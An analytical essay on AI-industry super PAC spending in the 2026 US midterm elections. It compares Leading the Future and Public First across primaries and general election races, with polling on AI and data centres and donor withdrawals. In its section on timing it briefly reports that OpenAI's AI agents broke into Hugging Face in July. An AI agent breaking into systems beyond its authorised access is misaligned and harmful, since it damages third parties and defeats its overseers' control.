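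Public First spent $13 million on the race, all of it through Jobs and Democracy. Rogelberg's figure of $19 million includes groups outside the network. Transformer classes two other groups as "pro-safety". You Can Push Back, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen set up, spent $3.3 million on Bores, and Dream NYC had spent $582,000 by early June. Together with Public First's spending, these sums don't quite reach $19 million. Later spending by Dream NYC or spending notices counted twice could explain some of the gap. Guardrails Alliance also spent an estimated $285,000 on advertising for Bores on 18 June.

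Stan's $15 million is harder to explain. The NPR report that WYSU carried put spending by groups linked to the two AI companies at more than $23 million, which also leaves about $15 million for Bores. The figure may well combine Jobs and Democracy with some smaller allies but leave out Larsen's group. It could also be a mix-up with the $15.6 million that Citation Needed showed in early July for all the Democrats Public First had supported, including Foushee and Allred.

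Public First alone spent over 50% more than Bores's attackers. The popular picture of Bores as a lone legislator facing the industry's money is accurate for the first months of the campaign but not the last.

### What the New York result meant

Leading the Future could present the defeat as a warning to other legislators. White told NPR before the vote that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the networks' real audience was other candidates who might take a position on it. Bores (2026) also saw the race as a signal to others, writing in The Nation that a win would show them they could withstand the industry's spending. He lost, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted his defeat among Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election.

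Bores's defeat is a weaker warning than it looks, because the network may not have caused it. Observers had expected Lasher to win. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, pointed out to Axios that Leading the Future had not celebrated. When asked about Bores, Leading the Future's co-founder Josh Vlasto spoke only about continuing to back candidates who want a national framework. On the same day in Utah, Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia won a state Senate primary after attacking AI money in politics. The White House had pressed him to drop his AI transparency bill. His win was only one state race, but a successful campaign of intimidation should have prevented results like it.

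Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought both networks had fallen short. Leading the Future had not kept a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat, and Public First had wanted to say that it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion". Kovacevich's view is hard to dispute on policy, since the winner had co-sponsored the same law as the loser. But the choice of candidate still mattered to the networks, because Bores had made AI his central cause and would probably have spent his time in Congress on it, whereas Lasher has other priorities and owes nothing to either side.

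Bores found some consolation in the publicity, telling The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Calvin went further and argued that a backlash had lifted Bores from single digits in the polls to within a few thousand votes of a seat. NPR also judged that the advertising had mainly raised his profile. Bores and Calvin have an interest in believing this, and Bores's allies spent far more on promoting him than Leading the Future spent on attacking him. Friendly advertising worth $13 million or more should raise an unknown candidate's poll numbers even without a backlash. But the attacks brought most of that money into the race, so Leading the Future probably did help make him famous.

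### Who won, and by how much

On paper, both networks did very well in the primaries. By CNBC's count on 9 July, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won, two were still waiting for their primaries and only Jackson had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and its candidates won all of them except New York's 12th.

Few of the 35 wins were close, and there is good evidence of a real contest in perhaps three. Among eight Leading the Future winners for whom Transformer or the filings log describes the result, seven took an outright majority or led by more than 30 points. The eighth, Buckhout, won by five points. Bean's open seat was also competitive. On Public First's side, Foushee won very narrowly, while Allred won by ten points and Mealer and De La Cruz by more. Kovacevich noted that the AI groups mostly support incumbents, who nearly always win. Their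 win record is therefore weak evidence of what the money achieved.

Sledge, however, reported that most of the primary money went to races in doubt, and the spending totals support this. New York's 12th district, Foushee's and Buckhout's races in North Carolina and the two in Illinois took about $26 million, just over half of the $50.7 million. Most of the networks' wins came cheaply, in races that were barely contested. The most expensive of the five races in doubt was a fight that Kovacevich did not expect to see again soon.

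## The general election: where the money went and who won

Neither network spent as much on any general election race as it had on New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent the most on supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. That spending came to between $4 million and $5 million, including ads in her primary runoff. Public First's largest known expense was $600,000 to oppose Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado. Graham and Evans both lost, and Democrats won control of both houses of Congress.

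### Leading the Future's safe seats

By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent about $5.1 million of its $7.4 million on general election races that forecasters did not consider contested. The known sums for individual candidates were modest, such as $252,901 for Kevin Hern in Oklahoma. On 16 October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the network had disclosed about $4.65 million of spending over the previous month, mostly in uncompetitive races.

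About $200,000 of that supported Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas and a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin saw this as a sign of how far the network had strayed from its original aim of discouraging AI regulation. White has a simpler explanation for this kind of spending, which is that crypto and AI groups put fairly small sums behind near-certain winners to buy or reward loyalty and to improve their win rates. Moran was useful for both purposes because he was very likely to be in the next Congress. He may also agree with the network about preemption, even though he co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act.

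In some safe seats, spending nearly stopped after the primary. White's tracker shows that crypto and AI groups together spent $2.84 million supporting Ritchie Torres, a Democrat from the Bronx whom Leading the Future had backed in June. All but $5,000 of it came before the primary. Torres won again in November.

Fox News described Montana's 1st district as reliably Republican when Leading the Future backed Aaron Flint in the Republican primary there. In November, Flint conceded to the Democrat, Sam Forstag, who led by 51.5% to 45.7%, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, a tally for Fortune (Sataua, 2026).

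Sataua put the network's spending on Flint at $590,428 for the whole election cycle. The network probably spent that money on the primary, although Stan repeated the figure directly after the network's general election total, which makes it look like general election spending. By 26 October, Graham was the only candidate the network was supporting in a contested general election race. Sataua's figure also seems incomplete, because earlier filings had shown $877,000 for Flint by late June.

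### South Carolina

Darline Graham took over the Senate seat of her brother, Lindsey Graham, after his death, and ran for a full term in 2026. She faced Ralph Norman, a congressman, in a runoff for the Republican nomination on 25 August. MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump, spent $827,000 to back her on the final day (Kinnard 2026, *MAGA Inc. spends $827,000 to back Darline Graham on final day*). She won, and Vespa (2026) credited Trump's endorsement in *Trump's Endorsement Pushes Darline Graham Over the Top in SC Senate Runoff*.

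American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, had supported Graham in the runoff, probably because Graham was an outspoken supporter of data centres and a Republican Senate nominee in South Carolina could normally expect to win. Leading the Future therefore probably thought the seat was safe when it first backed Graham, though this became the one contested race on which it spent heavily.

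The race then tightened, and the network spent more. Building the Future, its new committee for supporters of data centres, had put in $400,000 by mid-October. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Darline Graham Gets Help From the Data Center Industry* (2026), called the race "unexpectedly tight" and reported that the data centre industry was starting to spend on elections for the first time, with electing Graham as its "first goal".

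Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, a doctor, used both the senator's views and the money behind them against him. In September her campaign launched a website, *Data Center Darline* (2026), which quoted Graham saying in a Republican primary debate, "I just said I'm for data centers". It gave the amount that a "pro-AI super PAC" had spent on the race and named the donors, including Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. It also warned of higher household electricity and water bills, and described a $2.8 billion data centre that Spartanburg residents were fighting in court.

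At least one of its claims was doubtful. The site accused Graham of using one of her first acts as a senator to support a bill that gave data centres nearly $70 billion in tax breaks. But one of the articles it cited was about the Republican tax law of July 2025, which she can't have voted for because Congress passed it while her brother still held the seat.

AI groups were only part of Graham's outside support. A Republican super PAC put $5 million into the race, according to CBS News' *GOP super PAC pours $5 million into Darline Graham's South Carolina Senate race*. Outside groups had spent $4.5 million attacking Andrews and $2.1 million promoting Graham since early September, according to *Darline Graham Gets $6.6 MILLION From Outside Groups in Campaign Bailout* (Erfan, 2026), from an openly partisan newsletter, which cites the Post and Courier, a South Carolina newspaper. Most of that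 money came from Security Is Strength PAC, which is aligned with Graham. Graham needed the help because her own campaign had $610,000 left and Andrews had outraised her by more than six to one in the previous quarter.

Five days before the vote, the Senate Democrats' main super PAC added $750,000 of digital advertising for Andrews, according to Political Wire's *Senate Democrats' Super PAC Spends in South Carolina* (2026). The first ad was to attack Graham over rising costs and present Andrews as an opponent of corruption. Andrews won 51.1% to 46.7%.

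### How much of the money went to the runoff

Published totals for the AI money behind Graham differ by about $700,000. Sataua reported $4,801,981, which Stan rounded to $4.8 million, while White reported nearly $4.1 million. White and Sataua published within three hours of each other on 4 November, and both relied on White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch.

There are two likely reasons why White's total is lower than Sataua's. Sataua's figure covers American Mission and Building the Future, and White may have left out Building the Future, which had already spent $400,000 by mid-October and could have reached $700,000 by the vote. Alternatively, White may have written before the last spending notices reached the tracker. Both totals include the runoff, so neither measures general election spending alone.

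On 28 September, more than a month after the runoff, the Andrews campaign's website put American Mission's spending on Graham at just over $1.1 million. American Mission can't have spent much more than that on the runoff, and probably spent less. That leaves at least $3 million for the general election if White's total is right, or $3.7 million if Sataua's is.

Only about $2.3 million of this had been spent by 26 October. Leading the Future must have spent at least another $700,000 on Graham in the last eight days, or at least $1.4 million if Sataua's total is right. The network spent roughly $2.8 million on all its general election races in those days, so at least a quarter to a half of that went to its one contested race. Leading the Future had avoided most contested races, but it kept supporting Graham when the race became close and its support became a line of attack.

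### Public First's late start

In July, Public First's Brad Carson said the group planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms. By 22 October, it had spent in 14 and was only just turning to the general election.

Public First's reasons for waiting are unclear, but it was not out of money. Hashim and Irwin reported that in mid-October it gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety who was running for the House in San Francisco. That was nearly three times the $1.1 million of general election advertising that Public First had bought by 26 October, a total that excludes the gift because it went to another committee.

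The one large direct expenditure was in Colorado's 8th district, where Public First spent $600,000 against Evans. The Democrat, Manny Rutinel, unseated him. According to White, Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, had also spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the primary. White counted the result as a win for the "AI safety" side of the industry.

### Results in the contested races

The table lists contested November races in which either network spent money at any stage. White's tracker rates all of them except Florida's 25th as toss-ups or leaning to one party. Sataua included Florida's 25th among the most competitive races. The table gives a range where sources disagree about a sum.

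| Race | Network | Position | Spent | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | For Darline Graham (R) | $4.1M–$4.8M | Runoff and general | Lost 46.7–51.1 |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future | For Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000–$877,000 | Probably primary | Lost 45.7–51.5 |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | For Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000 | Primary | Lost 46.8–50.1 |
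| Florida 25th | Leading the Future | For Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000–$310,000 | Unclear | Won 51.5–46.4 |
| Florida 25th | Public First | For Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Probably primary | Lost 46.4–51.5 |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First | For Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000 | Primary | Lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First | Against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | General | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | For Pete Ricketts (R) | $263,000–$274,000 | Primary | Won 50.3–43.7 |

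Most of this money was not spent on the general election. Public First's spending on Singer probably came before the Florida primary in August, because that spending and the $600,000 spent against Evans add up to more than the network had spent on the general election by 26 October.

The Democrat won every race in the table between a Democrat and a Republican, whichever network spent money on it. Ricketts was the only Republican to win, and his opponent, Dan Osborn, was an independent. Leading the Future's only winning candidate was a Democrat. Public First wants the stricter AI rules that most voters favour, but Singer and Marques, whom it backed, both lost. Republicans had hoped to gain Marques's district through a redrawn map.

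Public First probably lost an even larger primary investment in Texas, where it had spent $1.49 million to help Carlos De La Cruz win the Republican nomination in the 35th district. *RE: Election Night 2026* (2026), a memo from The Bench, a Democratic group that supports candidates in difficult seats, reported that Democrat Johnny Garcia improved on his party's 2024 result there by 21.3 points. Trump had carried the district by only about 10 points.

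### The tallies and the networks' reactions

According to Stan's summary of Sataua's tally of the closest races, most Republicans supported by either network lost. WIRED, which Stan also cited, judged that Leading the Future had not really affected the midterms. It found that most of the network's roughly $10 million of general election money went to safe seats. This is consistent with the figures for South Carolina, since even if all the money spent on Graham had gone to the general election, more than half of the total would have gone elsewhere.

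By White's count, the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning of 4 November. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side, but crypto groups spent $64 million of the losing money on one Senate race in Ohio. The two AI networks had spent money in only five of the twelve races, and White lists general election spending by them in just two. Leading the Future was on the losing side in South Carolina, and Public First was on the winning side in Colorado's 8th district.

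Democrats won two of the four other competitive races that White had listed as too close to call. Flint conceded in Montana, where the forecaster Decision Desk HQ had also projected a win for Forstag, and Bill Huizenga, a Republican whom crypto groups had supported, lost Michigan's 4th district. These results bring the count to eleven losses in fourteen races, excluding Arizona's 1st and California's 34th. In a longer review on 13 November, White found that crypto and AI groups had won all the races in which their candidates were never at risk of losing.

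Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. But the network had supported several of the losing Republicans, so it had more reason to celebrate the new Congress than its own record. Any account Leading the Future gave of the results drew little attention.

### Whether the money failed or backfired

Some critics said the money had backfired as well as been wasted. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article in In These Times, argued that technology companies and their executives had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on both parties and mostly lost. Among the AI networks' races, South Carolina is the best case for a backfire, because Andrews used the spending itself as an argument against Graham.

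But Republicans lost almost everywhere that night, including where the AI networks had spent nothing. They lost at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to an Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) called it by some measures the Democrats' best result since Watergate.

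Voters had many other reasons to reject Republicans. The technology journalist Casey Newton listed high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Newton also thought anger at the administration's support for Big Tech was a powerful factor. But Hashim wrote that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. In South Carolina, complaints about AI are hard to separate from complaints about prices, because the case against data centres was partly about electricity bills.

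The swing against Graham in South Carolina was similar to the swings against Republicans in two other Senate races. Trump won the state by about 18 points in 2024 and Andrews won it by 4.4, a swing of about 22 points. The Bench reported swings of 21 points in Kansas and 25.5 in Texas. According to White, AI groups had spent only $81,000 on the Republican in Kansas, none of it from the two networks. A Republican senator could evidently lose that much ground without Leading the Future's involvement.

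In South Carolina's 1st district, however, the Democrat Nancy Lacore improved on the 2024 result by 14.1 points, about 8 fewer than Andrews did statewide, so something besides the national mood may have hurt Graham. The data centre attack is one possible cause, but so are her short time in office and her opponent's huge fundraising advantage. The Bench also publicised its best results, so its figures make the typical swing to Democrats look larger than it was.

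The effect of the money is even harder to judge because outside groups tend to spend most where their candidate is already in trouble. Heavy spending and defeat would therefore often go together even if every advertisement won votes. Graham's allies spent heavily because the polls were close and her campaign was running out of cash, and she lost by 4.4 points. The result alone is not enough to tell whether she would have lost by more without the AI money, or by less because Andrews would have had no donors to name.

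Other big spenders also lost. Gioino (2026), in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, reported that Elon Musk's preferred candidate lost in Texas, and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. Their defeats could mean that voters had turned against rich donors in general, or only that rich donors had mostly supported Republicans in a bad year for the party.

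The same doubts apply to Public First's success in Colorado. Evans was defending a contested seat for an unpopular party, and the $600,000 spent against him came late, so Rutinel might well have won without it.

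## First explanation: the public turned against the industry

Several critics of the industry think the networks held back because their support had become a liability to the candidates who received it. Voters dislike AI companies, they argue, so an opponent can win votes by publicizing the networks' spending, which appears in public filings. If the candidate loses more votes this way than the networks' advertising wins, the support does harm. A donor who expects that will stay out of close races, where a small loss could decide the seat, and spend in safe seats instead.

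Matt Sledge gave this as the main explanation in his article for The Intercept. Campaign finance and industry observers told him that the networks seemed to have realised how far the public had soured on AI. One of them, Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen, said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Sledge suggested that the New York primary had pushed the industry out of the limelight. On The Intercept's podcast, he said the super PACs' whole existence, about a year, had followed the change in public opinion.

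David Dayen had made a similar argument four weeks earlier in The American Prospect, a progressive magazine. In *AI Has Become a Punching Bag*, Dayen (2026) wrote that even the industry's biggest tycoons were holding back because their money "might hurt candidates more than it helps".

That comparison is the hardest part of the argument to establish, because nobody has published a measurement of either side of it. Suppose one voter in five learns about a candidate's AI money, and one in twenty of those switches to the opponent because of it. The candidate loses 1% of the vote and the opponent gains it, so the margin moves by two points. The money hurts the candidate only if the advertising it buys moves the margin back by less than two points.

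### What voters told pollsters

Most Americans wanted more regulation of AI before the primaries were fully under way. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 people in February and March, asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Some 65% said too little, including 53% of Republicans, and only 8% said too much. The survey also asked who should lead regulation, and those answers were more favorable to Leading the Future, which wants one set of national rules. On that question, 52% chose the federal government and only 15% preferred the states.

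Specific rules were popular too. The Program for Public Consultation's *CG Questionnaire Iowa Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) asked about AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as those on loans, hiring or health insurance claims. Nationally, 78% favoured requiring new programs to pass a government-designed test before use, with almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats. On 30 October, Stanciuc (2026) reported a poll in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* in which voters put safety measures ahead of winning the AI race. Those priorities conflict with Leading the Future's argument about competition with China.

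Many people also thought AI was developing too quickly. On 8 October, Scripps News reported that 64% of Americans in a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research said AI was developing "too fast" (*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, Gold had reported that half of the voters in another survey thought so (*The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026). Because these were different surveys, the higher October figure isn't good evidence that opinion changed in those three weeks.

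Data centres are less popular than AI itself. In June, the progressive news site Common Dreams cited an NBC News poll in which 56% viewed AI negatively and 38% positively, and a Heatmap News poll in which Americans opposed data centres by 71% to 21%, a swing of 49 points in a year. Sledge pointed to a Gallup survey that found Americans opposed data centres in their own area. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), a survey of 1,100 likely voters on 19 and 20 July, found that opposition was still rising. But people can object to a large building nearby, or to its effect on their electricity bills, without having strong views on AI regulation.

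Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio for Guardrails Alliance, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. About three-quarters said that backing from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to support a candidate. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reported that AI money was even less popular than money from the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC.

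### Why those answers overstate the effect on votes

People who are polled about AI money learn from the question that a candidate has it, while most voters would have to find out for themselves. Curi (2026) noted on election day, in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, that the networks' advertisements largely avoided AI.

The "less likely" answers also don't show how many votes would change. A Democrat who would never vote for a Republican can truthfully say that AI money makes them even less likely to, and a loyal Republican can disapprove of the money but still vote for the candidate. People tend to disapprove of almost any kind of outside money when a pollster asks about it. That general dislike should affect the answers about both AI money and AIPAC, so the comparison between them is more informative than the three-quarters figure. Guardrails Alliance also had an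 interest in the result, because it was campaigning against candidates with AI backing.

Whether AI can change a vote depends on how much it matters to the voter compared with other issues. When Emerson asked likely voters in July for their top issue, 28% chose threats to democracy, 27% the economy, 16% immigration and 13% healthcare, which leaves 16% for all other issues combined. In These Times cited a Wall Street Journal poll in which 56% of voters called data centres a key issue in deciding their vote for Congress. The results are compatible because a voter can consider many issues "key" but has only one top issue. Emerson's question is the better guide to what might make someone abandon their party.

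Even if the networks believed the higher numbers, those numbers probably don't explain why they stayed away. The Data for Progress results seem to have come out only in October, when general election spending had already been low for months. Both networks had also done private polling in the New York race, so they probably didn't need a rival's survey to learn how voters felt.

### Data centres on the November ballot

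On election day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centres lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Voters worried about electricity costs and local control, according to Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026). Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) also mentioned pollution, and traced part of the opposition to years of work by Black environmental organisers.

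These votes are better evidence than polls because people were making real decisions. But they don't represent the country, since such measures tend to reach the ballot where residents have already organised against a project. No one voted on AI companies' political donations either, so a voter could reject a data centre and choose a candidate with AI industry backing on the same ballot.

Some candidates did campaign on data centres. In Texas, James Talarico, who won the Senate race, wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for them, and Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor, had called for a moratorium. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) found the issue in Democratic platforms all the way down the Texas ballot. After the vote, Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres had helped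 shape key races. Democrats gained almost everywhere that year, so it is hard to say how many of their votes came from this opposition.

### Campaigns against the money

A super PAC's support can hurt a candidate only if voters know about it, and by the autumn many groups were trying to tell them. In June, the advocacy group Demand Progress launched AI Money Watch, a website that uses FEC filings to show which candidates Leading the Future supports and opposes. At launch, it covered 21 races and 13 endorsed candidates.

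The organisers of a ChatGPT boycott run another campaign, backed by more than 50 groups, that asks politicians to pledge to refuse the network's support. According to QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, there is "no higher priority than making LTF toxic". A candidate can't stop a super PAC from buying advertisements, but one who has publicly refused its support has more reason to be embarrassed if it buys them anyway.

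Democrats also paid for advertising about the industry. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements on what the group calls tech accountability. It found only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. It cites estimates that the 2026 advertisements cost $60 million, about as much as both AI networks had spent on all their races by 26 October. Tech Oversight wants Democrats to campaign this way, so it had reason to count generously. The most common theme in the advertisements was living costs or corruption in Washington, rather than AI super PACs.

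One of those advertisements did attack a candidate, Laurie Buckhout, over AI money. Leading the Future had helped her in the March primary, and she lost narrowly in November. The attack fits the explanation well, but it also shows a problem with it. The network had put nothing into Buckhout's general election race by 26 October, yet opponents could still use its primary spending against her.

Two other advertising campaigns began in October. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, reported that Guardrails Alliance targeted candidates of both parties in competitive districts. Later that month, the Democratic group Tomorrow Together attacked Republicans' records on AI in four swing House races. Curi (2026), in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*, described the $4 million ad purchase as a test of whether voters' anxiety about AI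 could move votes. A week before the election, Democrats were evidently still finding out how well the attack worked.

Writing the day before the New York primary, Kelsey Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the cryptocurrency industry's methods don't work for AI, and pointed out that Alex Bores had gained support after Leading the Future attacked him. A plausible reason for the difference is that few voters had strong feelings about cryptocurrency, so its super PACs could advertise on other subjects without voters much minding who had paid. But Bores lost, and his own allies' advertising could account for much of his rise.

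The spending was also partly a signal to other politicians, Adam Kovacevich told Fortune (2026). Public hostility could weaken that signal too, because legislators have less to fear from attacks that bring them publicity and donations, and less to gain from support they have to explain to voters.

### What Sam Altman said

In an interview that Politico published on 5 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI companies' spending on midterm candidates was clearly not working. InoSMI's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation of the article, shows that he was talking about the public's opinion of AI. He said he understood why AI was so unpopular, doubted that putting money into politics would make people like it more, and thought the industry had to deal with the problems that worried the public. He added that many people in the industry did not understand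 this.

The headline *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) is stronger than Altman's remark. He said the money was not improving the industry's reputation, which is different from saying it was costing candidates votes. Leading the Future could win every race it entered and still leave AI as unpopular as before.

In August, Altman had said that industry leaders had done a poor job of explaining AI's benefits, according to Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has 'not done a very good job'* (2026). In the October interview, he put more of the blame on the industry's failure to address people's concerns. He also said he had stopped giving money to candidates because AI was at the centre of a political storm and OpenAI was doing more work with the public sector, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a condensed Chinese version of the interview.

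Altman doesn't run Leading the Future and had reasons to distance himself from it. OpenAI was supporting stronger safety rules by then, and its president Greg Brockman's gifts to the network had caused trouble among the staff. Altman's remark shows that a leading figure in the industry thought the spending was failing to win people over, but it isn't evidence of why the network chose the races it did.

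### Whether the timing fits

If public hostility caused the drop in spending, something should have changed between the primaries and the autumn. The summer's AI security incidents are an obvious candidate. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other incidents involved government websites. Within days of the Hugging Face break-in, an opinion piece in Common Dreams linked it to the industry's lobbying and super PAC money.

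The table sets public opinion and AI news beside the networks' spending.

| 2026 | Public opinion and AI news | The networks' spending |
|---|---|---|
| February–March | 65% say government has done too little to regulate AI | First primaries |
| June | Polls show 71% to 21% opposition to data centres | At least $12 million on New York's 12th district |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Leading the Future supports Kevin Hern in a general election race |
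| Mid-September to mid-October | 64% say AI is developing too fast | Leading the Future reports about $4.65 million, mostly in uncompetitive races |
| Late October | Democratic group tests AI attack ads in swing seats | Public First begins its general election spending; Leading the Future spends more |

The networks spent the most when data centres were already very unpopular, so public hostility can explain the drop only if it grew much stronger over the summer or opponents became much better at using it. The polls don't settle whether hostility grew, because none of them used the same question before and after the July attack.

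There is better evidence that opponents changed how they used the industry's unpopularity. In a primary, the candidates belong to the same party and many have little money for attacks. In a general election, a candidate faces another party with its own super PACs, researchers and advertising budget. The same $500,000 from an AI network could therefore be riskier for a candidate in October than in March, even if voters' opinions had not changed.

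At the start of the summer, few people seem to have expected the super PACs to cut back. On 17 July, more than three weeks after the New York primary, Axios wrote that the latest filings suggested the biggest spending might still be to come. Leading the Future then had $31 million available. Its later filings showed $34 million in cash across the network, according to Bot Mutiny, so it could easily have afforded more general election advertising than it bought.

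### Where the explanation runs into trouble

The clearest problem with this explanation is that Public First's spending fell proportionally much more than Leading the Future's. Public First wants the stricter rules that most voters favour, and it could have presented the summer's incidents as proof that it was right. If voters were punishing support for light regulation, Public First should have had less to fear than Leading the Future.

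Voters who distrust all AI companies may not distinguish between the networks. Nida Allam and Micah Lasher both criticised the AI money on Public First's side. But the risk of a backlash did not stop Public First from giving $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener.

Leading the Future's support for Darline Graham is the other main exception, because the network kept spending after the race became close and her opponent had made the money a campaign issue. The network may have felt committed because it had also supported her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in his primary. Voters also already connected her with data centres, so more advertising may have done her little further harm. Neither point explains why the network launched Building the Future, its committee for supporters of data centres, when opposition to data centres was at its height. A network trying to avoid attention would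 have been unlikely to choose that moment.

Claims that Leading the Future withdrew shortly before the election are also doubtful, because filings show that the network raised its general election spending by more than a third in the last eight days. Maegan Llerena and Theo Oshiro wrote in In These Times that it had pulled back weeks before the vote for fear of hurting candidates. They work with Make the Road Action, and QuitGPT lists Make the Road among the groups behind its pledge. They relied on a San Francisco Standard article. Its opening, which appears in Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026), quotes an anonymous Democratic fundraiser from Silicon Valley as saying, "They're trying to hide right now."

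Other unpopular donors kept spending. Elon Musk gave more than $400 million in the midterms, according to Curi, even though Democrats were using his name against the candidates he supported. Cryptocurrency groups also spent heavily in Ohio's contested Senate race. Musk and the crypto industry may have cared more than the AI super PACs did about control of Congress, or less about embarrassment, but their spending shows that donors don't always leave close races when their support becomes controversial.

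Neither network has said that it spent less because of public hostility. That is weak evidence against this explanation, because a political group would gain nothing by announcing that its support loses votes. Without such a statement, the explanation depends on how outsiders interpret the networks' conduct, and most of those outsiders wanted the industry to fail.

The best evidence for this explanation is that Leading the Future helped Buckhout and Aaron Flint win their primaries but had spent nothing on their close general elections by 26 October, despite having plenty of money left. It may have feared that its support would give their opponents another line of attack, but it may also have planned to spend mainly on primaries and leave the general election to the parties.

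## Second explanation: the donors pulled back

Leading the Future's rivals said it spent little because its donors had stopped paying. According to Bot Mutiny, Public First spokesperson Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez told The Intercept, "Its biggest backers are walking away". Two days later, an article on Cedar News described the super PAC as apparently "flickering out".

Much of what this explanation says about the donors is true. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna paid only half of the $50 million they had pledged. Another early donor later regretted giving, and the network reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. But lost donations can explain the drop in spending only if they left the network unable to spend more, or unwilling to spend what it had.

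### Pledges and receipts

The network sounded richer in its announcements than in its filings. The day after the launch in August 2025, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that it had "amassed" $100 million, though the network had announced only commitments. Its four main donors had paid $50 million by the end of that year. The network later said it had raised $125 million, and in April 2026 it put the total at more than $140 million. FEC records show that its main committee had received about $76 million by the end of June.

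Two things likely explain the gap of more than $60 million. Affiliated groups that don't publish their donors may have received some of the money, and the network may have counted promises, including the Brockmans' second $25 million, as money raised. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gap each accounts for.

Press reports also gave figures that don't match the filings. In June, an article carried by ArcaMax said the network had $25 million from the Brockmans and $100 million tied to a large venture capital firm, evidently Andreessen Horowitz. Those sums add up to the $125 million the network had spoken of, but the filings show only $50 million from the firm's founders.

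The four main donors last gave money in February 2026, and their $25 million was all that the main committee received in the first quarter, according to Axios. Everyone else had given the committee only about $1 million by the end of June, so it received at most that much in the second quarter. Hashim and Irwin reported that it received nothing in the third.

Donations therefore dropped before spending did. Leading the Future spent most of its $27.4 million in primary money after February, including on its June attacks on Alex Bores in New York, while receiving almost no donations. For much of that time, though, it may still have expected the Brockmans' second payment.

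### How Greg Brockman came to drop the pledge

In February, Leading the Future told The New York Times that the Brockmans would give the other $25 million in the first quarter (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). The money had not arrived by the end of March.

OpenAI's staff were unhappy about the first gift, which some saw as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. At a meeting in May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, about OpenAI's relationship with the network. In an interview that month, Brockman said he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Stan cites.

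*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor article based on internal Slack messages, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave employees a preview of a blog post on 1 June. OpenAI published its statement distancing itself from the network the same day. In it, the company said that groups campaigning on AI should "be honest about whom they represent" and avoid astroturfing (passing off an organised campaign as a grassroots one). OpenAI did not accuse Leading the Future of this, but it named no other outside group.

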